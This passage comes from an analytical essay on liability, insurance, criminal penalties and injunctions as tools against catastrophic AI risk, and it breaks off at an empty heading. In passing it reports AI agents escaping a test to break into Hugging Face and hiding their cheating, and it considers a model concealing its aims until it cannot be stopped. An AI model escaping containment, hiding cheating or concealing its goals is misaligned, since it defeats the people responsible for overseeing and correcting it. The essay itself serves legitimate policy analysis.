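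Weil's explanation of CT is ambiguous. He defines it as expected harm, but also says that estimating it means working out how much compensable harm the system has actually done. On the second reading, CT is $200 million and the award is only $500 million. The developer would then expect to pay $5 million for a risk worth $500 million, so Weil's proposal works as he intends only if CT means expected harm.

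The last part of the formula is meant to discourage developers from preventing only the embarrassing accidents. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test that had one link to the outside world. Closing that link would have prevented the break-in but done little to make the models less likely to attempt break-ins. If precautions against one kind of accident reduce the uninsurable risk only a fifth as much as the average precaution does, the $50 billion award falls to $10 billion. The developer therefore saves more by preventing accidents in ways that also make a catastrophe less likely.

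### Could a court award them?

American law currently requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and Weil would drop that requirement. He concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that no precedent bases such damages on risks that never materialised, and he thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make these changes.

The Constitution is harder to change. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected an award of $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. It said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would satisfy due process. The ratio in the example is 250 to 1. At 9 to 1, the largest award would be $1.8 billion, and the developer would expect to pay $18 million for a risk valued at $500 million.

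Supporters can cite *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit, a group that would include most potential victims of an AI catastrophe.

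Someone would also have to estimate N. Weil suggests testing whether a model could cause each kind of catastrophe, and how likely it would be to do so if it could. The jury would ask what the developer should have known when it released the model. Experts might disagree by a factor of a hundred, and if the jury accepted a risk of 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in 100,000, the award would fall from $50 billion to $500 million.

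Weil replied on the Institute for Law & AI's website that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on an estimate of that risk, even if nobody states it. This is true, but some policies need a much less precise estimate than others. A regulator that requires developers to isolate dangerous tests only needs to know that the risk justifies the cost, while a jury has to turn the estimate into a sum of money.

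Weil does not expect juries to be accurate, but he told the AXRP podcast that their errors matter little if awards are not systematically too high or too low, because developers respond to the average. This reasoning fails when an award can exceed what the developer owns. Suppose the correct award is $50 billion, the developer has $60 billion, and juries award nothing half the time and $100 billion the other half. The average award is correct, but the developer can never pay more than $60 billion, so it pays only $30 billion on average.

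### When near misses are rare

Weil's method reduces the judgment-proof problem without removing it. If near misses occur with probability *m*, each must carry an award of N ÷ *m*. A developer with assets A can pay this only if

*m* ≥ N ÷ A.

With N at $500 million and A at $100 billion, the chance of a near miss must be at least 0.5%, as it is in the example. A small risk of extinction is much harder to cover. American regulators value a life at very roughly $10 million, so eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of losing them all is an expected loss of $80 billion. The developer could pay the award only if the chance of a near miss were at least 80%.

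Some catastrophes may come without a near miss. A model that conceals its aims until it can no longer be stopped would cause no earlier harm for anyone to sue over. Weil accepts that his framework works poorly if developers expect few warnings. In a piece published by LawAI, he also observes that liability cannot easily deal with races between developers. If one company's progress leads its rivals to take more risks, a court cannot sensibly make that company pay for the harm its rivals cause.

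Very large awards would also give developers a reason to hide near misses. A company with a 10% chance of being caught would disclose a $50 billion liability only if the further penalty for hiding it were more than $450 billion. Victims may need the developer's records to learn what caused their injuries.

### Strict liability

The victim of an AI accident must normally prove negligence by identifying a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the accident. According to Weil, courts do not accept the argument that a reasonable company would not have built the system. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) describes the general problem that a negligence rule encourages companies to take care but does little to limit how much of a risky activity they undertake, including research and development.

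Strict liability avoids both difficulties. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. The law already makes people pay for the harm these activities cause, even if they were careful, and courts could extend that rule to AI without a new statute.

In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Geistfeld argues that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect. He says its supporters overlook how much it would raise the cost of insuring against injury. Lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other administrative costs amount to at least a dollar for every dollar that victims receive. This is a good reason to use ordinary insurance for everyday accidents, but it matters less for catastrophic risk, where liability is mainly meant to make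 developers more careful.

### Compulsory insurance

A company that could never pay for all the harm it might cause has little reason to buy full insurance. If the developer with $100 billion insured itself against the $10 trillion loss, 99% of its premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people. A legislature can make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers.

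Weil would make the amount of insurance a developer must carry depend on how dangerous its model's capabilities are. The developer would need insurance based on the model's expected capabilities before training it, and on its measured capabilities before releasing it. It could go ahead only if an insurer agreed to take the risk at a price the developer could afford. This partly answers the objection about rare near misses, because an insurer may worry about a catastrophe that the developer considers impossible. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Harvard Law School's announcement of a talk by Weil, lists such insurance alongside strict liability and punitive damages in his framework.

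But insurance can make a company less careful. In another of Shavell's examples, a utility worth $200 million must buy $1 billion of cover. If the insurer cannot tell how well the utility trains its staff, training them better will not lower the premium, and the utility no longer has its own $200 million at stake. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that compulsory insurance tends to improve safety when insurers can observe how careful a company is, and to weaken it when they cannot. An AI insurer could check whether a developer isolates its tests, but would find it much harder to judge whether a model has hidden aims.

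A legislature could instead require companies to own a minimum amount of assets, but this would exclude some companies for no good reason. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could cause losses of up to several million dollars but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. A $2 million minimum would exclude an owner who has less than that but would be willing to pay $100,000 for the risk.

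### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Insurers have been cautious about AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims from business policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers worry especially about correlated losses, because a fault in one widely used model could harm thousands of policyholders at once.

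In 2025, underwriters at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from malfunctioning AI tools through a start-up called Armilla. Such policies help a business whose chatbot gives a customer bad advice, but they are far too small to cover a catastrophe.

The Financial Times also reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks and had considered setting aside investors' money or creating a captive, an insurer that it would own. A captive would add no outside money or independent judgement of the risk, so a law on compulsory insurance should not accept one as a developer's only cover.

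### The nuclear precedent

The United States dealt with a similar problem in the 1950s, when electricity companies would not build nuclear plants without protection from enormous liabilities. Private insurers offered only $60 million of cover per plant. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability at the combined $560 million.

Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a pool funded by the industry. Each large plant now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all reactor owners must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in annual instalments. With about 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions total just over $16 billion. Liability is capped at that amount, and Congress has promised to consider what else victims should receive. In return for the cap, companies give up many of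 their legal defences after a serious accident, which makes their liability close to strict.

Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The pool has never had to cover a much larger accident. But pooling gives each company a financial reason to care about safety at its competitors' plants. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up an institute to inspect and rate its members' plants.

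The liability cap is the most controversial part because it acts as a subsidy, relieving companies of the worst losses. But unlimited liability does not ensure that companies bear those losses. Japanese law made Tepco, the owner of the Fukushima plant, liable without limit for the 2011 disaster. The company had 120 billion yen of dedicated cover, while later official estimates put the cost above 20 trillion yen. The government financed the compensation and took control of Tepco.

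The table compares several sums with the $10 trillion harm.

| Money available | Amount | Share of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported cover in 2025 | $300 million | 0.003% |
| Largest current insurance policies, according to Weil | $10 billion | 0.1% |
| American nuclear pool | $16 billion | 0.16% |
| All the assets of the developer in the example | $100 billion | 1% |

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a similar pool for AI. If a developer could not pay for the harm it caused, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. Riskier companies would pay more, perhaps according to their computing power and AI revenue, much as American banks pay for deposit insurance. A company that may have to pay for a rival's accident has a reason to watch that rival, and it may understand the technology better than a regulator does. Lawfare presents the plan as a way to deal with regulators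 being slow to understand new systems.

However, there are about 95 American reactors and only a handful of frontier developers. Five developers with $100 billion each could together pay for 5% of a $10 trillion harm, and paying would ruin them all. Weil similarly thinks that holding several defendants jointly liable would raise the largest payable harm less than tenfold. Companies that monitor one another closely might also use what they learn to limit competition.

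### The government as insurer of last resort

Only governments can raise trillions of dollars, so some proposals would have the state insure the risks that private insurers refuse. Each developer would pay a fee equal to the expected harm. In the near-miss example, the developer would pay $500 million before each release. It would not need $50 billion, and the plan would not depend on a near miss happening. The fee would influence developers even if the feared outcome were extinction, after which no insurer could pay anybody.

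The fee is therefore much like a tax on risk, and the government would have to decide how much to charge. It could survey experts, but their estimates would vary as widely as they would in a trial over punitive damages. Developers would also press for low fees. The American government's flood insurance programme charged many homeowners less than their risk justified, and in 2017 Congress cancelled $16 billion of the programme's debt.

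A government that offered this cover free of charge would make the problem worse. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and Congress agreed to pay most of the losses from a very large attack without charging a premium in advance. This persuaded insurers to offer cover again. It probably did not encourage much carelessness, because property owners can do little to prevent terrorism, but AI developers have far more control over the risk they create.

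### Choosing between liability and regulation

The four considerations in Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* point in different directions for frontier AI.

**Knowledge of the risk.** Developers know their own models best, which is a reason to favour liability. Weil (2024) relies heavily on liability in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, and he argued on the AXRP podcast that it does not require the government to know which precautions would make a system safe. According to Lawfare, regulation can also soon become outdated, for example if a rule covers only models above a certain size and smaller ones then become dangerous. But nobody has experience of an AI catastrophe, so developers' knowledge gives them less of an advantage than it does for ordinary accidents. Under liability, a developer that underestimates the danger will also take too few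 precautions, whereas a regulator can overrule the developer's judgment.

A company's limited ability to pay strongly favours regulation, because the company can afford to obey a safety rule even if it could never pay for the catastrophe the rule prevents.

Weil expects victims to be able to trace many AI harms to a particular system. That is plausible for a break-in by a developer's agents, but less so for a weapon someone designed with the help of a freely available model. Courts can increase damages to make up for the chance that a developer escapes a lawsuit, but this makes the developer even less likely to be able to pay.

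**Administrative costs.** Courts cost money only when someone sues, while a regulator costs money every year. This often favours liability, but the advantage is smaller for frontier AI because there are few developers to regulate. If one developer made one release a year like the one in the near-miss example, a regulator with a budget of $100 million would pay for itself if it reduced the risk by a fifth.

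The case for regulation, such as licences, inspections or compulsory tests, is therefore strongest for catastrophes that no company could pay for. Liability is better suited to smaller accidents, which companies can pay for and often know best how to prevent.

Shavell also points out that, under regulation alone, a company that follows every rule pays nothing for the risk that remains, so it may still build too many dangerous systems. Liability can make the company pay for part of that risk, but a court might decide that a safety statute has replaced victims' right to sue. Weil therefore wants any such statute to include a savings clause stating that the statute leaves that right intact.

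## Whether the threat of prison deters executives and researchers

A developer held liable cannot pay more than it owns, but a court can imprison its executives and researchers whatever their wealth. Prison also punishes the people who made the decision, whereas shareholders bear most of the cost of a company's fine.

### What prison adds to a fine

Suppose a founder owns 2% of a developer worth $1 trillion, and releasing a model without the required safety tests would raise the company's value by 1%, or $10 billion. The founder's share of that gain is $200 million. If the company has a 10% chance of paying a $1 billion fine, the founder's share of the expected fine is $2 million, so a founder who cares only about money would release the model.

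If the penalty were five years in prison for the founder instead of a fine, at the same odds, the threat would work only if the founder would refuse to serve five years in exchange for $2 billion. Many people would refuse, especially those who are already rich, because another billion dollars would change their lives much less than five years in prison would.

A company can often pay an executive's legal costs and sometimes a personal fine, but it cannot serve a prison sentence for them. Prison also keeps the offender out of the laboratory for a while, though the company can appoint a new chief executive and continue training the model.

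### The responsible corporate officer doctrine

Executives of large companies can often say that they did not know what their staff were doing. The responsible corporate officer doctrine takes away that defence for some offences against public health and safety. An executive can be guilty if they had the authority to prevent or correct a violation and failed to do so.

The doctrine comes from *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some of the drugs were mislabelled or below standard. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. It held that the federal food and drug law applied to anyone with a "responsible share" in the illegal shipment.

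John Park, the defendant in *United States v. Park* (1975), was the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him. He left the problem to his subordinates, and a second inspection also found rodents. The jury convicted him, and his fines came to $250. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction, saying that the law required executives to look for violations and set up measures to prevent them. An executive could still avoid conviction by showing that he had been powerless to prevent the violation.

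Park's position resembled that of an AI executive who hears that a model has escaped from a test, leaves the repairs to the security team and then learns of another escape. But the doctrine applies only to an existing offence, and none yet fits this case. SB 53's penalties are civil, and the federal hacking statute requires intentional access. The proposed AI Agent Accountability Act would come closer by punishing a failure to take reasonable precautions. A legislature could also name responsible corporate officers in an AI safety law, as Congress did in the Clean Water Act.

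Sentences under the doctrine are short. Austin and Peter DeCoster ran an Iowa egg company whose eggs caused a large salmonella outbreak in 2010. Investigators found no evidence that either man knew the eggs were contaminated. A judge sentenced each to three months in prison, and an appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016. By contrast, Stewart Parnell, who ran the Peanut Corporation of America, received 28 years after he knowingly shipped contaminated products that caused an outbreak linked to nine deaths.

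A legislature would find it hard to combine the doctrine with very long prison sentences. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court treated a possible ten-year sentence as a reason to require proof of knowledge, although the statute did not mention knowledge. A court would probably be just as reluctant to send an AI executive to prison for 20 years only because of the job they held.

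### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would punish

The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September 2026 requires a guilty state of mind. It would permanently ban anyone from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing artificial superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. It would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need the department's permission to build such models, and separate permission to release them.

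According to Tom's Guide, the 20-year maximum would apply to "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals" who recklessly break the law. On that description, a junior researcher at a large developer might not face prison under this provision, although someone doing the same work alone would. Federal law separately punishes people who intentionally help others commit crimes, but a prosecutor would probably have to show that the researcher knew what the company was building. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate, forfeit assets and face forced dissolution, the "corporate death penalty".

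The recklessness standard matters because developers do not know exactly what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. A prosecutor would have a strong case if executives approved a training run after their company's own forecast gave a 30% chance that the model would surpass humans in most fields, but a weak case if the forecast gave a chance of one in 10,000.

Executives' public statements could also show that they knew of the risk. The 3 September announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quoted promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their models became too dangerous to operate. Sanders and Casar present the bill as a way to hold the companies to those promises.

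The bill has not become law. Tom's Guide describes it as still in committee, and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an AP report in the Los Angeles Times, gives it "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress. Unless both houses pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### How the definition changed

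Between their summary of 3 September and their announcement of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate republished, the sponsors narrowed their description of superintelligence.

| | 3 September | 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with human performance | Matches or exceeds it | Exceeds it |
| Breadth | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | "Most domains" |
| Alternative test | Can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

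The earlier summary from Sanders and Casar also covered systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level, a phrase missing from the later announcement. A system that equalled an average person at a wide range of office work could have counted as superintelligence under the earlier version, but under the later one it would have to do better than people in most fields.

American courts strike down a criminal law as unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it lets officials enforce it arbitrarily. The phrase "exceeds human cognitive performance" does not specify which humans to compare the system with. A system that beat the average adult in 80 of 100 fields, but the leading specialist in only 30, would be a superintelligence by the first comparison but not the second. The bill would also need to define how to count fields, since mathematics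 could count as one field or many.

The government could reply that these questions concern a real system, which experts can test. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that increased sentences for people with previous convictions for crimes posing a "serious potential risk" of injury, mainly because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime instead of looking at what the defendant had done. But the ability to disempower humanity raises a similar difficulty, because nobody can safely test it in full. A jury would have to rely on experts' predictions, and experts disagree widely.

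The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Current models may already qualify. Axios reports that the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hide their cheating. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen argues that the bill's sponsors attribute the banned traits to AI already in use. Their announcement does describe models that get around restrictions to hack computers, create new viruses and automate AI research.

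That may be deliberate, because Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous abilities such as developing biochemical weapons. But the phrase "deceive humans" is very broad. A chatbot that bluffs in poker deceives its opponent, and it would be strange to treat the chatbot like a system that conceals an escape from its developer.

A legislature could avoid much of this uncertainty by having an agency publish a list of tests and passing scores, much as American regulators maintain schedules of illegal drugs. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) warns that the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* weakened agencies' authority to interpret the terms in statutes. However, Congress can still expressly authorise an agency to define a term. The recklessness requirement would also help, since courts tolerate more uncertainty in a law that punishes only people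 with a guilty state of mind. Prosecutors would find it hard to convict an executive of recklessly building a superintelligence if the executive could not have recognised it as one.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The 20-year maximum sentence in Sanders and Casar's bill is five years shorter than the minimum for the main federal offence of unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, although they call it similar to existing penalties for that conduct. Under 42 U.S.C. 2272(b), anyone, inside or outside the United States, who knowingly participates in developing an atomic weapon without authorisation faces 25 years to life in prison and a fine of up to $2 million.

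18 U.S.C. 832 is a better comparison. It sets a maximum of 20 years in prison for helping the nuclear weapons programme of a foreign terrorist power. Section 2272(a) sets a lower maximum of ten years for wilful breaches of certain rules on nuclear materials and facilities, unless the offender intended to harm the United States or help another country.

There are reasons to punish the AI offence less severely than the nuclear one. The nuclear law requires knowledge, whereas an executive could break the AI law through recklessness. It is also much clearer what an atomic weapon is. On the other hand, the nuclear law covers anyone who knowingly takes part, including scientists, while the AI bill's prison sentences are reportedly for decision-makers and people working outside companies.

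Actual sentences can also be far shorter than the statute allows. Prosecutors accused Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a former physicist at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, of offering to help Venezuela develop a nuclear weapon. He had been dealing with an undercover FBI agent posing as a Venezuelan official. Mascheroni pleaded guilty to other charges, including passing on restricted nuclear data, and in 2015 a judge sentenced him to five years.

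### Certainty and severity

The bill's long maximum sentence may matter less than the chance of being caught. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed decades of research and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime more reliably than the severity of the sentence. He found little evidence that lengthening already long sentences deters many people.

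One explanation is that people care less about distant years than about the next few. If an executive discounts the future by 10% a year, five years in prison weigh about as much as 4.2 undiscounted years, and 20 years weigh about as much as 9.4. Quadrupling the sentence therefore makes the threat only 2.25 times as strong, whereas quadrupling the chance of punishment makes it four times as strong. An executive also loses their job and reputation on conviction, however long the sentence is.

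Like the felony studies that Becker cited, most of this research concerned street crime. Executives plan further ahead, take legal advice and usually have more to lose, so prison could deter them more than it deters burglars. But if they know that the authorities rarely discover what happens inside a developer, a 20-year maximum sentence would do little to deter them.

### Price-fixers and bankers

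Price-fixing provides some of the best evidence on whether prison deters executives, because the United States has imprisoned people for it for decades. In 1961 a judge sent seven executives from the electrical equipment industry to jail for 30 days each. Congress raised the maximum sentence from three years to ten in 2004. Average sentences rose from about eight months in the 1990s to about 20 months in the following decade. The longest sentence for price-fixing alone appears to be five years, which the shipping executive Frank Peake received in 2013.

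American prosecutors say that prison worries executives more than fines do. Scott Hammond, then a senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, reported that some international cartels had fixed prices in Europe and Asia but stayed out of the United States because their members feared jail. He also said that executives had offered to have their companies pay larger fines if they could avoid prison, but never the reverse. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from officials who had an interest in showing that their policy worked, and it does not indicate how many cartels prosecutors never found.

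The threat of prison can also reach executives abroad, but slowly. German police arrested Romano Pisciotti, an Italian executive accused of fixing the price of marine hoses, while he was changing planes in Frankfurt in 2013. Germany extradited him the next year, and he received a two-year sentence. Italy might well have refused to extradite its own citizen.

In price-fixing cases, the first company to confess can escape prosecution and protect its cooperating employees, so every member of a cartel has to worry that another will confess first. Prosecutors would often lack this advantage in AI cases, because a developer that secretly trains a banned model has no partner that might report it. The law could create similar pressure within the company by giving immunity to the first employee who came forward.

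British prosecutors, by contrast, do not appear to have charged anyone with the offence Parliament created after the financial crisis to deter reckless bankers. The offence took effect in March 2016 and carries up to seven years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that a senior manager's decision caused a bank to fail, that the manager knew it might, and that the manager's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected.

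The lack of prosecutions for causing a British bank to fail does not prove that the threat of prison has no effect, since few banks have failed since the offence took effect in 2016. Senior managers may also have become more cautious. But the offence is a poor model for frontier AI because prosecutors cannot bring charges until the disaster has happened. An AI version would have to punish the reckless decision itself, such as approving a dangerous test without adequate isolation.

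### He Jiankui's three years

The closest example of a scientist imprisoned for creating something widely considered too dangerous is He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Doctors already had safer ways to prevent infection, and the editing could have caused harmful changes that the girls might pass on to their children.

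In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. The court found that the group had forged ethical approval documents. China had no specific crime of implanting edited embryos, so the court convicted the men of practising medicine illegally. A specific offence, with a maximum sentence of seven years, took effect in March 2021.

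The prison sentence came too late to prevent the births of the twins and a third child with edited genes, but it interrupted He Jiankui's work. After his release in 2022 he returned to gene-editing research, but said he would not start another pregnancy until society accepted it. Nobody has publicly announced the birth of another gene-edited baby. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said in 2019 that he wanted to implant edited embryos, but does not appear to have done so.

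This makes He's case mildly encouraging for supporters of prison. But most scientists in the field had condemned his experiment before the court did, and Russia's health ministry opposed Rebrikov's plan, so it is hard to tell how much the prison sentence contributed. Interest in the technology has also continued. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Preventive, an American start-up whose investors included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised $30 million for embryo-editing research. The company had reportedly looked at countries where the work would be legal, including the United Arab Emirates. Researchers would have even more reason to persist with superintelligence, because it has far more funding and there is much less agreement that nobody should build it.

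### Developers who think they are right

The threat of prison deters people least when they consider their work beneficial or inevitable. A founder who expects superintelligence to cure most diseases may accept the risk of prison as a sacrifice. A founder who expects a less careful rival to build it anyway may even think stopping would be wrong.

Supporters can reply that a frontier developer depends on many people who are less committed. If a secret training run needs ten senior people, and each has an independent 80% chance of agreeing to take part, the chance that all ten agree is about 11%. The company can replace those who refuse, but each refusal delays the run and creates another potential whistleblower. Some employees already want a ban. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported the bill, saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely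 wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

A government that wants superintelligence will not help another country imprison the people building it. President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", as Roll Call reported, and critics worry that an American ban would give China the lead. Sanders compares the problem to the Cold War, when Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. His bill would direct the United States to seek such agreements, but American developers could be imprisoned under it before China had agreed to imprison its own. Some companies prefer voluntary limits, but Casar responds that no other industry works that way.

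A successful prosecution can end in a pardon. Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, served four months in prison in 2024 after admitting that his company had failed to maintain adequate money-laundering controls. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025. A President can also grant a pardon before prosecutors bring any charges, as Gerald Ford did for Richard Nixon in 1974. An executive with political connections may therefore be much less deterred by the threat of a federal sentence.

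States could partly remedy this by creating their own offences, because the President cannot pardon state crimes. Prosecutors also usually have five years to charge a federal crime, which is longer than a presidential term. A developer who avoids charges under one President might therefore face them under the next, unless the first had already issued a pardon.

### Scapegoats, silence and lost research

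The wrong person could also go to prison. Mark Forkner, a technical pilot at Boeing, was the only individual American prosecutors charged over the 737 MAX crashes. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. An AI developer might similarly blame the engineer who configured a failed test, even though executives set the deadline and the security budget. Supporters can point out that the Sanders-Casar bill concentrates on decision-makers, and that the responsible corporate officer doctrine was designed to reach executives like Park. But both depend on prosecutors being willing to charge a chief executive who has excellent lawyers.

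Fear of prison, like the fear of heavy fines, may also discourage disclosure. Under the Fifth Amendment, people can refuse to answer questions if the answers might incriminate them, but companies cannot. After a near miss, the engineers who understood it best might refuse to talk to investigators. Managers might tell staff to stop putting warnings in writing.

Punishing people less if they come forward would also help. In American aviation, pilots who report an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though this protection does not cover crimes. A similar rule for AI would have to exclude executives who deliberately broke a ban. Otherwise, a company could train a superintelligence and then report itself to avoid punishment.

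Daniel Castro, president of the technology think tank ITIF (2026), called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" and argued that more capable systems could speed up medical and scientific research and lower costs for families. Casar also expects AI to contribute to medical breakthroughs, and told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. Castro and Casar disagree about whether medicine needs the systems that the bill would stop. Narrow systems that predict the shapes of proteins have already helped biologists without exceeding humans in most fields, but nobody can rule out that a more general system would find treatments they miss. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, wants lawmakers to confront the risks but favours "a more measured approach" than the bill.

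The threat of prison could also deter safety research. To find out whether a model can help make a weapon, researchers may remove its safeguards or train it further to bring out the ability. Under a broad ban on precursor characteristics, that work might itself count as developing a prohibited system. A researcher facing up to 20 years in prison would want more than a prosecutor's assurance that the law is not aimed at safety research. The bill would have to exempt authorised tests clearly, but narrowly enough that a developer could not describe an ordinary training run as safety research.

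## Court orders, licences and dissolution as alternatives to punishment

A longer sentence will not stop a founder who is willing to risk prison to build superintelligence. A court might still stop the company by ordering it to halt a training run, or a regulator might by refusing it a licence.

### How an order differs from a penalty

A preventive order requires a developer to stop or change an activity, whereas a penalty punishes past conduct. When a court issues such an order, it is called an injunction, and disobeying it is contempt of court. The judge can fine the company for every day it disobeys or jail the people responsible until they comply.

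Contempt fines can grow far beyond the caps in AI laws. In 2023 Twitter missed a deadline to give federal prosecutors data from Donald Trump's account. The judge had set a fine of $50,000 for the first day, doubling daily, and Twitter owed $350,000 when it complied three days later. If it had taken 20 days, it would have owed about $52 billion.

Becker's condition for deterrence is p × S > G, where p is the probability of punishment, S is its severity and G is the gain from breaking the law. A judge enforcing a court order can raise S until it exceeds any gain. The judge also knows which company to watch, so p is high unless the company can disobey in secret. The order still works by deterrence, and it is most reliable when it also binds someone else, such as the cloud company that supplies the chips. That company has much less to gain from the training run and can end it whether or not the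 developer agrees.

### California's suit

On 16 November 2026, Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI's business and its foundation. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI removed protections from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in an exploitable environment.

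The state's first claim is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its testing and letting agents enter other people's systems. The second is public nuisance, which means harming or endangering a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. The nuisance claim does not require the state to prove that anyone intended the break-in, and proving intent is the main obstacle under the hacking statute.

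Bonta wants injunctions and abatement (removal of the source of the nuisance), as well as money. California courts have ordered abatement on a large scale before. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld an order that three companies pay to remove lead paint from older homes, because they had promoted the paint knowing it was harmful. Other states interpret public nuisance more narrowly. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that public nuisance law did not cover marketing a lawful product.

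According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the state seemed to be singling it out for a problem that all the major developers have found. That is a weak legal defence, but a court order against one developer does leave its rivals free to overtake it. No court had ruled on the state's claims when the suit was reported in November.

### Florida's request to halt development

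Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the main allegation is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe although it gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings. The claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance.

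On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction that would go much further than those allegations. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that it would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval, and from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida.

Uthmeier relied heavily on OpenAI's statements. Altman had told the UN Security Council that the company "should not train models" without an extremely strong case that humans could control them. Uthmeier described the order he requested as a rare injunction that the defendants had "publicly endorsed", according to his brief, quoted in Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*.

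OpenAI answered that it had already paused training its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also said rules should cover the whole industry. A voluntary pause does not necessarily defeat a request for an injunction, because the company could end the pause at any time.

The request has two other weaknesses. Most of Florida's original case concerns how OpenAI sells ChatGPT, and a judge may doubt that misleading advertising justifies a ban on developing new models. Florida's power is also limited geographically. The statute behind the motion provides for injunctions "effective throughout the state", according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, but OpenAI could develop its models elsewhere.

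The only reported ruling is procedural. OpenAI had moved the case to federal court, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The request for an injunction was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

Eight other states sued OpenAI on 14 October in separate but coordinated suits (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They want courts to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

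### Suits by nonprofits

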